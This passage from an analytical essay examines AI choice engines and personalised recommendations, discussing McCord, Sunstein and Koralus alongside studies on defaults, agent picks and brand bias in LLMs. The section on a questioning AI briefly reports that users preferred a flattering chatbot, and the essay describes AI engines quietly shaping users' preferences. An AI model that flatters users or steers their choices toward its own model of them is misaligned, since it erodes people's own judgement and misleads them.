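Brendan McCord replied to Sunstein in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*. He accepts that choice engines could work, and thinks this makes them dangerous. In his version of the car purchase, a woman who follows a well-designed engine's advice may get a better car than she would have found herself, but she hasn't weighed the trade-offs or questioned her own priorities. Doing this once hardly matters, but McCord expects that if she did it for every significant choice for a decade, she would lose the judgement needed to overrule the engine well, even though she would still be free to do so.

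McCord thinks Sunstein uses only part of what Mill and Hayek argued. Mill also valued choosing as practice. In McCord's reading, Hayek thought that people create knowledge by dealing with uncertainty and living with the results, so nobody can collect that knowledge in advance. For example, Carla may find out how much she minds a car with a high boot only by lifting shopping into it every week.

The process could also reinforce itself. The more often the engine chooses better than Carla would, the more sensible it is for her to defer to it, and the less practice she gets. McCord adds that people used to an honest engine would be easy for a dishonest one to exploit, and that those who already deliberate well would lose least. Sunstein shares part of this concern. In *Algorithmic Harm* (2026), he and Bar-Gill argue that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable to harm from personalised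 algorithms.

McCord's evidence includes a 2025 study by Bastani and others in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice assignments but 17 percent lower on exams they took without it. This supports the general idea that people learn less when a machine does the work. But McCord's claim is about the ability to work out what one wants, which the exams did not measure.

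Cars are also an awkward example for his argument, because someone who buys one every eight years gets little practice at choosing them, even without an AI system. His argument is stronger for everyday choices, such as what to cook or listen to, where people can try something, regret it and do better the next day. Yet these choices also seem the safest to delegate, because each one matters so little.

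### Who decides what counts as a mistake

A choice engine is supposed to recommend what a person would choose if she had enough information and no biases. McCord objects that the engine decides which of her wishes are biases, and so sets the standard by which it measures its own success.

The engine's recommendation to Carla can depend on how it treats her enthusiasm. The efficient car would leave her $3,500 better off, but she loves driving the other one and says the pleasure is worth $4,000 to her. If the engine accepts that figure, the fun car comes out $500 ahead. If it treats half of her enthusiasm as an impulse that will fade, the efficient car comes out $1,500 ahead. The arithmetic is right both times, and she would probably experience either recommendation as help.

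Sunstein offers a partial answer in an earlier paper, *Hayekian behavioral economics*. He proposes looking at what people choose when they are informed, decide actively, pay attention to everything relevant and show no bias. A designer could, for instance, ask people who have owned the fun car for three years whether they would buy it again. Their answers would give the engine an external standard. But Carla may differ from those owners, and the designer still needs some idea of what a bias is to recognise people without one. In *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?* (2023), Sugden questioned the label "Hayekian" because the method sets aside the preferences people's own choices reveal.

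McCord goes too far when he says that the engine *necessarily* sets the standard. Sunstein suggests that an engine could rank cars both with and without counting the harm their emissions do to others, and show the buyer both lists. It could likewise tell Carla that the answer depends on whether she expects her enthusiasm to last. She would then make the decisive judgement herself, using the engine's calculations.

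His point about time is harder to answer. If Carla follows the engine for years, it will help form her later preferences, so her agreement with it will prove less and less. McCord calls this constitutional drift. She may feel she is becoming more rational when she is only coming to resemble the engine's model of a rational person.

### A system that asks questions

Refusing all such help also has drawbacks. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus describes a dilemma between losing agency (the ability to act effectively) and losing autonomy (ownership of one's judgements). People who turn down AI may struggle with the growing number of complicated decisions, especially if their competitors use it, while those who accept it may end up with what he calls "autocomplete for life".

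Koralus doubts that personalised nudges can solve this. If Carla sees a warning and Ben doesn't, they can't complain about it together, which makes the nudges' designers harder to hold to account. He also asks who would pay for an agent that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked, and concludes that many personal nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the system. This second argument is weaker, because most people in the phone-limit experiment chose to restrict themselves, so some would probably buy an agent that got in their way.

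Koralus's alternative is an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. Such a tutor makes sure that students have faced the main questions about whatever view they hold, without trying to win them over to a particular one. In his view, a change of mind is a person's own if it comes from taking a good question seriously, whoever asked it. The aim is to reach a judgement that further relevant questions would not overturn. He calls this state erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning.

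He gives the example of someone in a hurry who usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. The delivery app shows a large sign with what is most popular in the area, and the customer changes the order for fear of missing out. On reflection, the customer would not accept that fear as a reason. In Carla's case, the system could ask how often she drives on open roads, where she would enjoy the fun car, and how she would feel about its fuel bills in the fifth year. She might still buy it, but she would better understand her reasons.

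A question can also steer people, as when a salesman asks a father whether he cares about his children's safety. Koralus accepts that asking a question doesn't guarantee that it helps someone think, and he requires the system itself to seek the truth. He also wants users to own and control their systems, keep their deliberations private, and be able to choose among competing systems. Carla can check some of this, such as who owns the software, but she would find it hard to tell whether its questions favour one answer.

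Too many questions would bring back the overload that people wanted to escape, so Koralus asks people only to respond to questions that arise, not to hunt for every possible one. Low demand may be the bigger obstacle, because a tutor takes more effort to use than a chatbot that flatters. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three chatbots, more than half chose to continue with the flattering one.

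### Whether delegating small choices frees effort

The best argument for delegation is that attention is limited, so a person who stops worrying about small things can think harder about large ones. *The Double Dividend of Nudges* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024) tested this in a laboratory. In each one-minute round, participants could earn 30 euro cents by finding the largest of five sums, and up to 30 more by matching pairs of cards. If they ignored the sums, a preselected answer counted. For one group, the preselected answer was correct more often than for a baseline group, and participants knew how reliable it was. Another group got easier sums but no better default.

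| Change from the baseline group | Better default | Easier sums |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the sums | −26% | −39% |
| Performance on the sums | +18% | +21% |
| Performance on the card game | +22% | +22% |

People did use the effort they had saved, and where they gained from it depended on their mental capacity. Among the quarter with the least capacity, 89 percent of the extra earnings from better defaults came from the sums. Among the quarter with the most, only 3 percent came from the sums and nearly all the rest came from the card game.

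Making the task easier therefore worked at least as well as supplying the answer. It also cut the share of cases in which people ignored the sums completely from 16 to 8 percent. An engine that worked out Carla's fuel costs and left the weighing to her would be closer to this treatment, and would keep more of the practice that McCord wants to protect.

In the experiment, though, a paid alternative was always one click away. Carla could use the afternoon she saves to compare mortgages, or she could spend it scrolling through her feed. The rounds were also too short to show how relying on good defaults for a long time affects people's judgement.

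An experiment in *'Good Nudge Lullaby'* (de Haan and Linde, 2018) comes a little closer to the case of an AI system making the choice. Participants repeatedly chose among six options that were hard to compare. One group's default was always the best option for 25 rounds, while the other group's was random, according to *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), an article from NHH, the Norwegian business school where de Haan and Linde worked. Then both groups got random defaults. The people who were used to good defaults soon noticed that something had changed, and many stopped following the default, but as a group they still chose worse than the others.

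This supports McCord's warning that honest engines prepare people for dishonest ones. If Carla's engine gave excellent advice for years and its owner then began taking money from carmakers, she might notice and still follow it too often. The experiment doesn't show that her judgement would have declined, because people may choose badly out of misplaced trust while still being able to compare the options. De Haan himself thinks people find a choice more attractive when they have made it before.

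### What AI agents choose

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, examined the choices an AI makes for people. They used records from 1,000 American Facebook users, dating from 2007 to 2012. For each user, they had GPT-4o choose between two pages, such as Beyoncé and Grilling Out, 50 times. They gave a generic agent no information about the user, and gave a personalised agent the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a short profile based on their posts.

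Both agents tended towards popular pages. Compared with a random pick from each pair, the generic agent's selections were less distinctive by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalised agent's by 0.08. The user already followed both pages in every pair, so the result shows which of a person's existing interests an agent puts first. The users had never faced these choices themselves, so it does not show agents overruling them.

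In a second study, 348 people picked 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, books and podcasts, and agents then made the same number of picks for them. This time the personalised agent worked from a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Agent's picks compared with the baseline | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
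| Facebook pages: distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages: variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Films, books, podcasts: distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books, podcasts: variety of topics | +0.29 | No clear difference |

The generic agent chose items that were far more popular than those people chose for themselves, while the personalised agent chose less popular ones. The personalised agent's picks were also less varied than people's own, by 0.18 standard deviations on a measure of how similar the items were to one another. So personalisation made selections differ more between people but somewhat narrower for each person. Holtz and colleagues found a similar pattern with podcasts on Spotify.

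Distinctiveness and variety fell further when, instead of picking all the items together, the agent picked them one at a time. An agent that buys things as they come up would work this way. People with unusual tastes generally didn't get unusual selections unless the agent had seen what they had chosen in the same catalogue.

Another result bears directly on condition 4. Matz and colleagues also had people choose for themselves from a catalogue shown in random order or in an order set by either a generic or a personalised ChatGPT. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. Keeping the final decision seems to have protected people from most of the effect, at least when they could see all 150 items, which nobody can do with everything on a video platform.

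### Brands that assistants favour

An assistant's own preferences may also influence a purchase. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with 207 questions on each of ten topics. The researchers wrote the questions to suit nine types of user, such as people on a budget or people who care about the environment. They asked each question in a new chat and recorded the top five recommendations in every answer.

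GPT-4o put Tesla in its top five for 92 percent of the questions about electric cars, Gemini for 91 percent and DeepSeek for 89 percent. Across all ten topics, each model included its most frequent choice in 70 to 76 percent of its answers. American electric car makers took two to four times as many places as Asian ones, although the world's best-selling maker, BYD, is Chinese.

People don't necessarily buy a brand because it appears in the top five, and Tesla may well belong on most shortlists. The researchers also asked everything in English, so some of the tilt towards American brands could reflect a reasonable guess about where the user lives. They ran the tests in March 2025, and much newer models have since come out. The "users" were types of question, so an assistant that remembers Carla's earlier conversations might give her a more personal list.

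If the pattern persists, it weakens condition 2, that the person can see and choose among rival offers. Every car stays on the market, as Sunstein requires, but a buyer who considers only five will rarely think of any others. Switching assistants would not help much when all three favour the same brand. Koralus points out that companies already sell services to get businesses mentioned in ChatGPT's answers. Carmakers could end up competing for recommendations from a few models, and would learn less about what drivers want.

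Neither study shows a change in anyone's tastes. The audit involved no real users, and the people in the experiment by Matz and colleagues did not have to watch, read or listen to anything the agents picked. A study could test for such a change by having an agent choose films for people like Carla for a year, then letting them choose their own from the full catalogue. Comparing their choices with those of people who had chosen for themselves all along would show whether they had come to want what the agent gave them.
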